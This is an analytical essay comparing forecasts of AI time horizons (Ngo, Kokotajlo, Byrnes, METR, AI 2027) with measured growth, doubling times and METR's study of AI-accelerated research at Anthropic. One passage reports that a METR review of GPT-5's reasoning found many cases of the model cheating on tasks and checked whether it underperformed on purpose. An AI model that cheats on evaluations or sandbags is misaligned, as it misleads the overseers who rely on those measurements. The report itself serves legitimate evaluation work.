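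Of Ngo's two duration forecasts for the end of 2025, one was right and the other overestimated AI. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of other people's forecasts, finds that those about 2025 mostly overestimated AI too, and notes that people who make bold short-term forecasts are more likely to expect impressive AI. Ngo's correct forecast was the safer one, because several days was far beyond anything a model could do in 2023.

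The 50% software horizon has since reached about a working week, with GPT-6 Astra. Ngo's forecast ran only to the end of 2025, so this result doesn't count against it, but it is relevant to the next date he gave.

### A factor of ten every 18 months

In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, mostly agreed with Ngo's list. He predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do whatever it could not do by the end of 2025, except possibly manual labour. He also asked Ngo how long AI would take to act coherently over several days.

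Ngo called his answer "very haphazard". He treated a day as 10,000 seconds, put current AI at one second, and guessed that t would grow tenfold every 1.5 years. Getting from one second to a day would then take four tenfold increases, or six years, so he expected coherence over several days in six to seven years, in 2029 or 2030.

The answer depends on the starting value of t. In the post, Ngo described current systems as close to one minute. At the same growth rate, t rises from 60 seconds to one hour in 2.7 years, which roughly matches his "couple of years", and to 10,000 seconds in 3.3 years, or about September 2026. Starting from one second, t doesn't reach one hour until late 2028. Ngo's one-hour and multi-day forecasts are therefore consistent only if they start from different values of t.

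The forecast growth rate of ten times in 18 months is a doubling every 5.4 months. At that rate, the time horizon would have doubled six times, growing about 60 times, in the just over 32 months between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, an increase of about 91 times. Measured growth was therefore ahead of the forecast by a little over half a doubling, or about three months in 32. The correction of March 2026 may have lowered the Opus 4.5 figure by up to 20%. With the full 20% reduction, growth was about 73 times and the error was a quarter of a doubling.

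This is a very good result for a guess made almost two years before METR published a trend. METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, fitted to models from 2019 to 2025, implies growth of only about 33 times over the same 32 months. But Ngo was lucky, and he didn't claim much precision. He said someone could probably convince him to double or halve the 1.5 years. Doubling it implies growth of about 8 times and halving it about 4,000 times, a range that includes almost any plausible result.

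Growth has since been faster than Ngo forecast. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the software horizon doubled a little over nine times in 42 months, compared with 7.7 doublings at Ngo's rate. The provisional error is about one and a half doublings, and the change from TH1.1 to TH2 could account for part of it. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024. Threefold growth a year is equivalent to tenfold growth in 25 months, so Ngo's rate of tenfold growth in 18 months lies between the old pace and the new one. His guess was right for 2023 to 2025 partly because that period includes some growth at each pace.

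### Kokotajlo's table

Kokotajlo did not expect a constant rate. He replied with a table of t for each year, with one column for his own view and another, marked with a question mark, for what he took Ngo's view to be. Ngo's column reaches 10,000 seconds in 2029 and a million in 2032. Kokotajlo's stops in 2027 at "Infinity (singularity)", by which he meant AI with no limit on the length of task it can do.

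The table's first row describes AI at the time of writing, so the fairest comparison is with what METR had measured by May of each following year. The last column gives the horizons METR measured on software tasks, with their growth since GPT-4 in brackets.

| Year | Ngo, as Kokotajlo read him | Kokotajlo | Longest 50% software horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 s | 5 s | 3.5 min |
| 2024 | 5 s (5×) | 15 s (3×) | – |
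| 2025 | 25 s (25×) | 100 s (20×) | 1 h 32 min (26×) |
| 2026 | 100 s (100×) | 2,000 s (400×) | at least 16 h (at least 270×) |
| 2027 | 500 s (500×) | no limit | – |

Kokotajlo's forecast has the doubling time shrinking from 7.6 months in the first year to 4.4 in the second and 2.8 in the third. Even so, his forecast task length grows slightly less than Ngo's over the first two years. The measured growth was close to both, so it is not possible to tell from the 2025 figures which of them was right. Kokotajlo expected this, and wrote that, unfortunately, the two views would not diverge much until it was "pretty much too late".

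The two forecasts diverge in 2026. Measured growth is at least 270-fold, which is at least 1.4 doublings more than Ngo forecast and may match or exceed what Kokotajlo forecast. The measurement is poor because the early Claude Mythos Preview was at the ceiling of the TH1.1 suite. The 2025 value also comes from the older suite, and the change of suite may have added two thirds of a doubling to the apparent growth in the last year. Allowing for that, the horizon grew at least 6.5-fold between May 2025 and May 2026, compared with fourfold in Ngo's forecast and 20-fold in Kokotajlo's. The evidence therefore supports faster growth than Ngo forecast but can't yet confirm Kokotajlo's steep curve.

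### Why the levels cannot be compared

Both men's forecasts look far too pessimistic when the comparison uses the horizon's length instead of its growth. Kokotajlo's entry for 2025 is 100 seconds, but Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 19,200 seconds, an apparent error of +7.6 doublings. The apparent error for Ngo's column is +9.6 doublings.

Most of that gap existed before either of them forecast anything. METR puts GPT-4's software horizon at 210 seconds. Describing the AI of 2023, which was then the present, Kokotajlo put the horizon at 5 seconds and Ngo put it at one second. Their scales therefore already differed from METR's by 5.4 doublings for Kokotajlo and 7.7 for Ngo.

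When another commenter asked, Kokotajlo explained that an entry of X meant AI could do "pretty much all relevant intellectual tasks of length X or less", not just at least one task of length X. METR's 50% horizon is much closer to the weaker reading, because it requires success on only half the tasks in one favourable domain. A footnote in METR's March 2025 announcement of its results described the measure as similar to t-AGI. The comparison is fair for the general idea, but it could easily lead readers to confuse METR's horizon with what Kokotajlo forecast.

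Kokotajlo's entry for 2026 was 2,000 seconds (33 minutes), and he expected AI at that level to be automating huge portions of AI research. OpenAI's o1 had a 50% software horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024. If that measure had been his milestone, AI would have reached it more than a year early, without the automation he expected.

OSWorld is a fairer, though narrow, test of Kokotajlo's forecast for 2025. Its median task takes people 112 seconds, close to his 100 seconds, and by the end of that year AI matched the human average on the benchmark. His forecast was therefore about right for computer use, where AI was relatively weak. However, "pretty much all" intellectual tasks is a higher standard than parity in one domain, and nobody has measured it. His forecast for 2026 is unresolved for the same reason. Poor results on METR's two judgment tasks count against it only if people could do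 such work in half an hour.

### Kokotajlo's reasons for acceleration

Kokotajlo gave two reasons for expecting each doubling to come faster than the last. First, he thought that once AI had become really good at all 2,000-second tasks, it would quickly generalise to much longer ones with a little more scaling and tuning. Second, he expected AI at that level to speed up AI research by automating part of it. This would bring 10,000-second tasks within a year, which would speed up research again.

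The first reason reflects a disagreement about training. Ngo cited a report by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra for his view that long tasks cost more to train on. Kokotajlo thought that developers could train mostly on short tasks and finish with a little training on longer ones. He estimated that transformative AI would need about 10^29 computing operations with the methods of 2020, and thought Cotra and others believed it would need something like 10^36, ten million times as many. He repeated the argument in November 2023 in *AI Timelines*, a discussion with Cotra and others, adding that this approach might take "a few years of tinkering".

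Manifold's *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)*, a market on whether AI would go from doing half of 15-to-60-minute tasks to doing half of 1-to-4-hour tasks in under a year, resolved YES. The middle of the second range is four times the middle of the first, which is two doublings. These would have taken 14 months at the old trend's rate of seven months each, so the step came faster than that trend implied. This is only a small piece of evidence. It doesn't show that skill on short tasks carried over to longer ones, because developers may simply have trained on longer tasks, and a single step doesn't show whether the next one will be quicker.

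Kokotajlo later commented that his table "seems to be holding up pretty well", since horizons had lengthened and the trend was "plausibly superexponential". Horizons had lengthened, but any forecast of growth would have been right about that. Superexponential growth was much less certain. METR had compared curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted far better than a hyperbolic curve, which is one form of superexponential growth. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, which tdko took as strong evidence against the superexponential curve in Kokotajlo's later scenario.

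The faster growth of 2026 again supports Kokotajlo's forecast, but it also fits other explanations. If reasoning models moved the trend from one steady rate to a higher steady rate, a curve through the whole period would bend upwards just as his does. Distinguishing the two would require evidence on whether doubling times keep shrinking within the era of reasoning models. Kokotajlo's second reason also requires that AI's own work on AI shortens the doubling times, which horizon data alone cannot show.

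### Byrnes's objection

Ngo and Kokotajlo disagreed about the shape of the curve. The researcher Steven Byrnes, who contrasted summarising a long book with inventing a laser sensor in a comment, doubted that task length was the right thing to plot. He thought that what a person does during a month of work matters much more than the number of hours.

Byrnes asked readers to imagine someone good at tinkering who receives a strange machine, unlike anything described on the internet. The person spends weeks taking it apart, swapping parts and watching what changes. By the end they can answer a question about it in one second, because they have built a detailed mental model. Byrnes had done something similar with a new kind of lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. After a month or two he had a web of concepts specific to that device and could immediately list how a weaker laser would affect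 its performance. He argued that the important step was the month of building concepts, and he expected that language models would never manage it without new algorithms. He distinguished knowledge that training stores in a model's weights from knowledge that a user supplies in the prompt, and argued that no prompt, however long, would turn GPT-2 into GPT-3.

Byrnes applied this to programming too. He thought coding assistants succeeded because most programming resembles something already online. He expected that language models would never be able to do unusual jobs that would take even a person who had read the whole internet weeks to puzzle out.

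Ngo replied that his framework already covered the case, because a month of new lidar research is a one-month task and so needs a one-month AGI. He thought it unfair to ask an AI the specific questions that one expert has spent a month on, because that tailors the test to the expert. He also disputed that the book summary was easy. He thought an AI might soon write a passable summary, since summaries improve gradually with the summariser's skill, but he expected AI to take much longer to match an expert who spent a whole month exploring the book's ideas and how they connect. He argued that a month of good work involves building concepts whatever the subject, so he expected AI to become able to do different one-month tasks at fairly similar times.

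Later evidence partly supports each of them. METR's domain study supports Byrnes on the narrow point that length doesn't always make a task hard. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a longer video adds few reasoning steps, whereas a longer programming task adds many, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. *AI ‘time horizons’ are mostly not about time* takes a view close to Byrnes's and tentatively attributes the METR trend mostly to data.

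In software, though, the time a task takes a person has predicted its difficulty for AI better than Byrnes's argument would suggest, and well enough to support a steady trend from minutes to days. His forecast about programming is now close to being tested. Models reportedly succeed at checkable tasks that take a person about a week, while he spoke of a few weeks spent on problems unlike anything online. If horizons reach a month, he was wrong if that includes tasks that require new concepts, but if it includes only tasks that resemble existing code, Ngo's framework will have measured the wrong thing. METR's finding that models produced no useful designs for new evaluations fits Byrnes's view better, although this is only one task. He still thinks something new is needed, and *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as expecting the next paradigm in "probably 5 to 25 years".

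## METR's extrapolation of March 2025 and the faster doubling since 2024

Ngo and Kokotajlo had guessed how fast task lengths would grow, but in March 2025 Kwa and colleagues at METR extrapolated from a rate they had measured. The 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, and if the results held for real software work, AI would within five years be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. Counting a month as 167 working hours, the METR team expected the horizon to reach one month between late 2028 and early 2031.

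That interval is narrower than METR's real uncertainty. METR calculated it by randomly varying its data many times and extrapolating the trend each time. This method accounts for noise in the measurements, but not for the chance that the trend itself would change or for the gap between METR's tasks and real work, which together made up most of the uncertainty.

METR also made looser claims when it announced the paper. It said that horizons were growing by one to four doublings a year, and that if the trend held for another two to four years, agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks. It added that even a tenfold error in the horizons would move these dates by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at seven months per doubling.

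METR had also noticed that growth was faster towards the end of its data. Fitting the trend to only the models from 2024 and 2025 brought the one-month date forward by about two and a half years. The middle of the published interval is around the end of 2029, so the faster trend pointed to mid-2027. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the recent data implied a doubling every three to five months but included only six points. METR kept the seven-month doubling time for its main forecast, which was defensible with so few points.

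### The score so far

The newest model in the paper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with a horizon of about 50 minutes on TH1.0 and an hour on TH1.1. In the table, the horizon starts at those values and doubles every seven months.

| Model | Suite | Seven-month trend | Measured | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | TH1.0 | 1 h 26 min | 2 h 17 min | +0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | TH1.0 | 2 h 2 min | 4 h 50 min | +1.3 |
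| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | TH1.1 | 3 h 5 min | 12 h | +2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | TH2 | 6 h 7 min | about 40 h | +2.7 (provisional) |

The value for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview published a few weeks before METR introduced TH1.1. With the value, the extrapolation can be scored for the end of 2025 on the suite that Kwa and colleagues had in mind.

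The errors grow steadily, as they do when a forecast has the right starting point but the wrong slope. If the true doubling time had been 3.5 months, the four errors would have been 0.8, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.6 doublings. The individual values are noisy, but the direction is clear. Even 5 hours, the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, is 0.7 doublings above the trend.

GPT-5's horizon already fit a four-month doubling time, which would have given it 2 hours 8 minutes, within a tenth of a doubling of what METR measured. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of the model cheating.

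METR's looser claims have been more accurate. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon doubled about 3.5 times a year, within METR's range of one to four. Week-long tasks arrived after a year and a half, sooner than the two to four years METR had expected. But that forecast has come true only in part, because METR wrote about generalist agents doing a wide range of tasks, and the week-long horizon the press reported for GPT-6 Astra is for checkable technical work.

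The one-month forecast is still open, but most of the doublings it requires have happened. Going from 1 hour to 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, of which 2.1 remain after reaching 40 hours.

| Doubling time | One-month horizon, counting from 1 hour in February 2025 | Counting from 40 hours in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | mid-2029 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | August 2027 | May 2027 |
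| 3.6 months | May 2027 | April 2027 |

Even if the doubling time returned to seven months immediately, the horizon would reach one month about a year before METR's interval begins. That date would fall inside the interval only if the doubling time rose above 12 months, slower than any pace METR has measured since 2019. This conclusion depends somewhat on TH2. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon were only 16 hours, the longest that TH1.1 could reliably measure, then with a seven-month doubling time the horizon would reach one month in August 2028, just before the interval begins. Most likely, METR's main forecast was more than a year too late, while its fit to 2024 and 2025 alone was right to within a few months.

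### Doubling times by window

The estimated growth rate of time horizons depends on the starting year. In January 2026, METR re-estimated its trend and found a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. The doubling time is shorter for each later start, which at first sight suggests that growth keeps speeding up.

A single change of pace would produce much the same pattern. Suppose horizons doubled every 7 months until the end of 2023 and every 3.5 months after that. A window that opens in 2019 would include five slow years and two fast ones, while a window that opens in 2023 would include only one slow year and the same two fast ones. The last column of the table shows the result of comparing the start and end of each window in this hypothetical case.

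| Models | Suite | Doubling time | With one change at the start of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | TH1.0 | 7 months | – |
| 2019 to 2025 | TH1.1 | 6.4 months | 5.4 months |
| 2023 to 2025 | TH1.1 | 4.3 months | 4.2 months |
| 2024 to 2025 | TH1.1 | 2.9 months | 3.5 months |
| 2025 only | TH1.1 | 3.7 months | 3.5 months |
| Reported with TH2 | TH2 | about 3.6 months | – |

The 2025 row compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of one hour in February with Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes in November. The doubling time between the same two models is 3.5 months on TH1.0, so the fast pace that year was not a result of the new suite. The 3.6-month figure for TH2 comes from Faisal's press account.

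*METR Time Horizons* averaged METR's two recent figures to get its headline doubling time of 3.5 months. It describes one figure as the trend for 2024 and 2025 and the other as the trend for 2025 alone, which seems to place both periods a year too late. A three-month doubling time for 2025 alone doesn't fit the 3.7-month doubling time between that year's first and last record-holders.

The 89-day doubling time probably slightly overstates the growth rate. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* saw stagnation in the 80% horizons after GPT-4, followed by a rapid rise. If the 50% horizon also stalled, a trend line fitted from early 2024 would start at the end of the lull and be steeper than the pace anyone could expect to continue. A line fitted from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would include the lull and be too shallow. In January 2026, forecasters got quite different answers for the end of the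 year depending on which starting date they chose. Within two months, Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her own software forecasts felt far too conservative.

### One change of slope, or several

If growth keeps accelerating, as Kokotajlo expected, rather than having sped up just once, doubling times should have kept shrinking since reasoning models appeared. A simple test is to split the record at two of the leading models and compare the doubling times in each part.

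| Stretch | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 (March 2023 to December 2024) | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| o1 to Claude Opus 4.5 (December 2024 to November 2025) | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra (November 2025 to September 2026) | 2.9 | 3.2 |

The large drop in doubling time from 6.2 to 3.9 months coincides with the first reasoning models. The later drop from 3.9 to 3.2 months is too small to trust, because it spans a switch in task suites from TH1.1 to TH2. If TH2 raised horizons by as much as TH1.1 raised GPT-5's, the latest doubling time would be 4.1 months instead of 3.2. Reading "a working week" as 30 hours instead of 40 would make it 3.7 months. For public models, a single change of pace is enough to explain the record, but a slow further acceleration would also fit.

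Statisticians who use all of METR's data run into the same problem. Jonas Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fits four reasonable growth curves to the TH1.1 results. The curves are similar for the past and predict results held out of the fit almost equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

A hypothetical example shows how much a steady forecast and an accelerating one can differ. Both start at one hour in February 2025. In the steady forecast, horizons always double every 3.5 months. In the accelerating one, the doubling time starts at 4 months and shrinks by 10% with each doubling. By September 2026 the steady forecast reaches about 37 hours and the accelerating one 56. That gap of 0.6 doublings is smaller than the effect on GPT-5 of the change from TH1.0 to TH1.1. By the end of 2027 the steady forecast reaches about 870 hours, or five months of one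 person's work, while the accelerating one reaches over 300,000 hours, or more than 150 years of work.

People who say in 2026 that the time-horizon chart shows superexponential growth, or that it rules it out, are relying mostly on a prior belief about which curve is natural. More precise measurement would help less than one might hope, because the two forecasts stay close together until shortly before the accelerating one rises sharply. Kokotajlo had said much the same about his disagreement with Ngo. Better evidence has to come from studying what caused the faster growth.

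### Whether the faster growth is real

The faster doubling since 2024 could be an artefact of METR's methods, a possibility worth checking before looking for other causes. Such an artefact could come from the human task times, the curve fitting, or the relation between task length and difficulty.

ErnestScribbler's re-analysis of 29 November 2026 allowed for uncertainty in METR's timings of humans. This widened the intervals around the horizons by 14% but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Timing errors can affect the horizons more than the doubling time. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, so are all the horizons, and correcting them shifts the whole line upwards without making it steeper. A 10% error would put a 3.6-month doubling time between 3.2 and 4 months, still far below seven months. The untested bias in who attempted the hardest tasks would mean that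 METR had understated the growth.

The choice of curve fit affects results more for the newest models. Alexander Barry's note for METR (2026) explains that results become more sensitive to analysis choices as models solve more of the tasks in a suite. The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had made growth look slightly too fast. Lowering the last point of the 2024-to-2025 window by 20% removes a third of a doubling out of more than seven, which lengthens the doubling time from 89 days to about 93.

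METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 from which of 26 AIs passed it. They then fitted a curve relating difficulty to human time, requiring only that the curve never falls. It is close to a straight line for most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

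In the flat stretch, a half-hour task is hardly harder for an AI than a two-minute one, so a small improvement lets it do many more tasks. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024, so the leading models crossed almost the whole stretch between those dates. The acceleration of 2024 may therefore be partly an illusion, with horizons growing faster while ability rose at its usual pace.

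Horizons kept doubling about every 3.6 months from o1's 40 minutes to GPT-6 Astra's week, a range where difficulty again rises steadily with task length. If the flat stretch in difficulty had caused the fast growth, growth should have slowed once models were past it.

The other evidence comes from Nguyen and Fithian's own analysis, which gives each AI an ability score based only on which tasks it passes and how hard those tasks are. METR's published horizons, on a logarithmic scale, rise almost exactly in proportion to these scores, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). Because METR assumes a straight line, its curve leaves out the flat stretch, which by accident makes the horizon a good measure of ability. The corrected horizons, by contrast, jump too easily between 2 and 30 minutes. A doubling on METR's chart represents about as much ability in 2023 as in 2025, so the steeper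 line means that ability on these tasks did grow faster. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth, which they call entirely empirical.

Their warning applies more to future horizons, because nobody knows how difficulty rises with length beyond 30 hours. If difficulty again rises little with length among the week-long tasks of TH2, a modest gain in ability could raise horizons from a week to a month, which would look like a new acceleration. If difficulty rises steeply, steady progress could look like a stall.

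The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score without using human completion times, also supports a speedup. According to *METR Time Horizons*, progress on the index became about twice as fast in early 2024. The index doesn't use METR's tasks or timings, but it draws heavily on tests with checkable answers, so it shares METR's main weakness of mostly missing work that is hard to check.

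### Reinforcement learning as a temporary boost

The change coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which suggests that they caused it, and *METR Time Horizons* bases a forecast on that explanation. The argument is that while reinforcement learning takes up a tiny part of the training budget, developers can multiply the computing power they spend on it many times over by shifting money from elsewhere, without buying more chips. Once it takes up a sizable part, that computing power can grow only as fast as the budget does.

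For example, suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year, and over two years a developer raises the share going to reinforcement learning from 1% to 50%. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, so growth falls to fourfold a year. Developers had room for such a rise. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model from January 2025, probably cost around $1 million, and the largest developers could afford a thousand times as much.

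*METR Time Horizons* expects growth to begin slowing in 2026 and return to a doubling every seven months in 2027. That rate would fit compute-driven progress, since compute and horizons have both historically grown by about three to four times a year. Horizons would still stay ahead of the old trend. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, they would be about ten times longer than after two years at the old pace, which puts them about two years ahead. The author calls this a best guess, and allows that growth could instead speed up if models become useful enough to hasten the developers' own research.

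*METR Time Horizons* attributes to Toby Ord the view that recent models do longer tasks mainly because developers let them think for longer, at greater expense. If so, this too could raise horizons quickly for a while and then stop, once a model's attempt costs nearly as much as a person would charge.

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) start from nearly the same facts but expect the opposite. They note that the gains from reasoning models came largely without larger training runs. To them, this suggests that developers have more clever techniques left to find and that capabilities are more likely to keep improving than to level off. The disagreement is over whether reasoning was a single lucky find or one of a series, which could keep the pace up indefinitely even though the boost from each find wears off. The record since 2019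 contains only one clear change of pace, which is too few to estimate how often such finds occur.

The 80% horizon rose only from 20 to 25 minutes between o3 and GPT-5, and commenters on *METR Time Horizons* thought they could already see the slowdown there. One described stagnation after GPT-4, a burst of progress as reinforcement learning grew, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. But a year after o3, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours. That is 3.6 doublings in about 12 months, or 2.9 after allowing for the change of task suite, so the horizon doubled every four months or faster over the year.

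The 80% horizon is also poorly suited to this purpose. METR warns that it is not an independent measurement, because METR fits a single two-parameter curve to all of a model's results. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens, which can lower the estimated 80% horizon even though the model has not become worse at anything.

Figures from inside OpenAI show how strong this effect can be. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. If a curve like METR's is fitted to each month's two success rates, the 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon grows only from 13 to 16 minutes. If the steepness of the curve is held constant instead, both horizons double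 every 3.5 months.

Naam uses OpenAI's 80% figures to argue that horizons on real work grew dramatically more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He has a good case about the length of the horizons, since a 50% horizon of around two hours is far below the week measured on TH2. His case about the growth rate is weaker, because a doubling time of 3.5 to 5 months is not far from METR's. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) relays a caution that OpenAI's staff may give agents different work as the models improve. If that work is harder, the success rate understates the progress.

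METR's public results neither show the predicted slowdown nor rule it out. If the doubling time had lengthened evenly through 2026, from 3.5 months in January to 7 in December, horizons would have grown from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes to about 26 hours by September. The reported horizon of a working week is 0.6 doublings longer, but the change of task suite could account for the whole difference. The 3.6-month doubling time reported with TH2 is evidence against a slowdown. The forecast's firmer claim, about 2027, is still untested.

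### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence about what caused the faster doubling comes from METR's report of 5 November 2026 on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had about 11 weeks of access between August and October. It saw benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training compute and spending on agents, and staff surveys, and it held about 15 interviews. The newsletter thezvi quotes the report at length.

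METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on evidence it could not publish, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

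METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, is one in which horizons were already doubling roughly twice as fast as before. METR is therefore describing a second speed-up on top of the one that came with reasoning models, at about the time when, according to the temporary-boost argument, the first should have started to wear off.

The estimate depends heavily on three internal Anthropic models that the public has never used. As thezvi notes, Anthropic's released models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in the rate. The internal models rule out that reading. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they finished training between July and October 2026. Points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope, so three strong models in four months can greatly change an estimate that covers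 only a year. Even the lower end of METR's interval, 1.5, would be a large change.

*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, reports METR's best guess that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up. If the pace is twice the old one and AI supplies 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times the old pace without it. METR thinks other causes probably mattered a good deal when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but don't explain why it lasted.

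METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the faster doubling since 2024. This weakens the simplest compute-based explanations, but it doesn't quite rule out the argument about reinforcement learning, which is that developers shifted compute from one kind of training to another. They could do that without total compute growing any faster than before. METR had compute figures for each kind of training, so it was able to check for such a shift.

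Outsiders can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might hold progress back, because Anthropic redacted it. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that some of METR's own team disagreed or were unsure. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly by how much. The surveys don't settle how much either. Users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A company whose staff were really 12 times as productive would presumably have more than doubled its pace, and METR calls such self-reports hard to interpret.

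If index scores and the logarithm of the horizon rise together, as they roughly did in 2024, a doubled pace at Anthropic would have shortened the doubling time, which has stayed near 3.6 months, to about 1.8 months. Starting from Opus 4.5 in November 2025, horizons would then have passed 190 hours, more than a working month, by September 2026. The best horizon reported for a public model is a working week. A speed-up of 1.3, the low end of METR's judgement, would have led to about 58 hours, which is much closer.

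Access may explain part of the difference, since Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models and Anthropic's strongest ones were internal. Anthropic may also be unusual. OpenAI has gained 16.4 points a year on its own version of the Epoch index since August 2025, according to the same Russian article. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimates for the frontier since late 2024, though the periods differ slightly. If OpenAI's models had sped up as Anthropic's did, its figure should have been far higher. The second acceleration therefore has good support from one company's internal models, but little support so far in the public record that forecasters have to match.

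The two explanations lead to opposite predictions for 2027. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress within 12 months, but added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that the seven-month pace will have returned by 2027. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, doubling every seven months would give about 190 hours by the end of 2027, and doubling every 3.6 months about 860. Those figures differ by two doublings, enough for METR to distinguish them if it has tasks that take people several months.

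## The time-horizon milestones of the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a few weeks after METR's extrapolation, assumed an accelerating curve, as his 2023 table had. In the scenario, a leading AI company automates its coding in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explained the modelling behind the March date. One of its two methods extends METR's trend in 80% time horizons until AI can do tasks long enough for it to take over coding. The AI Futures Project wrote in a blog post, *Beyond The Last Horizon*, that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start", but its own forecast depended heavily on the line bending upwards.

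### From a time horizon to a date

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. A company has one if 5% of its computing budget could run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The definition covers writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiment to run.

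The table gives their main inputs, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that the doubling time stays constant | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |
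| 80% horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

The starting horizon is METR's value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The doubling time is a compromise between METR's estimates of seven months for 2019 to 2025, 3.5 months for 2024 onwards, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified.

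Lifland's required horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. Lifland thought that a six-month horizon would be enough if measured on real work timed by the best engineers, but that the same AI would show a horizon of about ten years on an extended version of METR's tasks, with people timed METR's way. He was very uncertain, and his interval runs up to 1,200 years.

If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, n doublings take 4.5n months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on, and the first n take 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months in total. The next table applies these formulas to the two required horizons, counting from March 2025 and using working time.

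| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Making the AI fast and cheap enough adds time to each date, and the lead of internal models subtracts some, for a net delay of about three months. All of the resulting dates are later than March 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic got earlier dates partly by assuming that AI would already be speeding up AI research on the way to a superhuman coder. They also let every input vary, so some runs of their simulation combined a short doubling time with a low required horizon. With this method, the median run reached a superhuman coder in 2027 for both forecasters.

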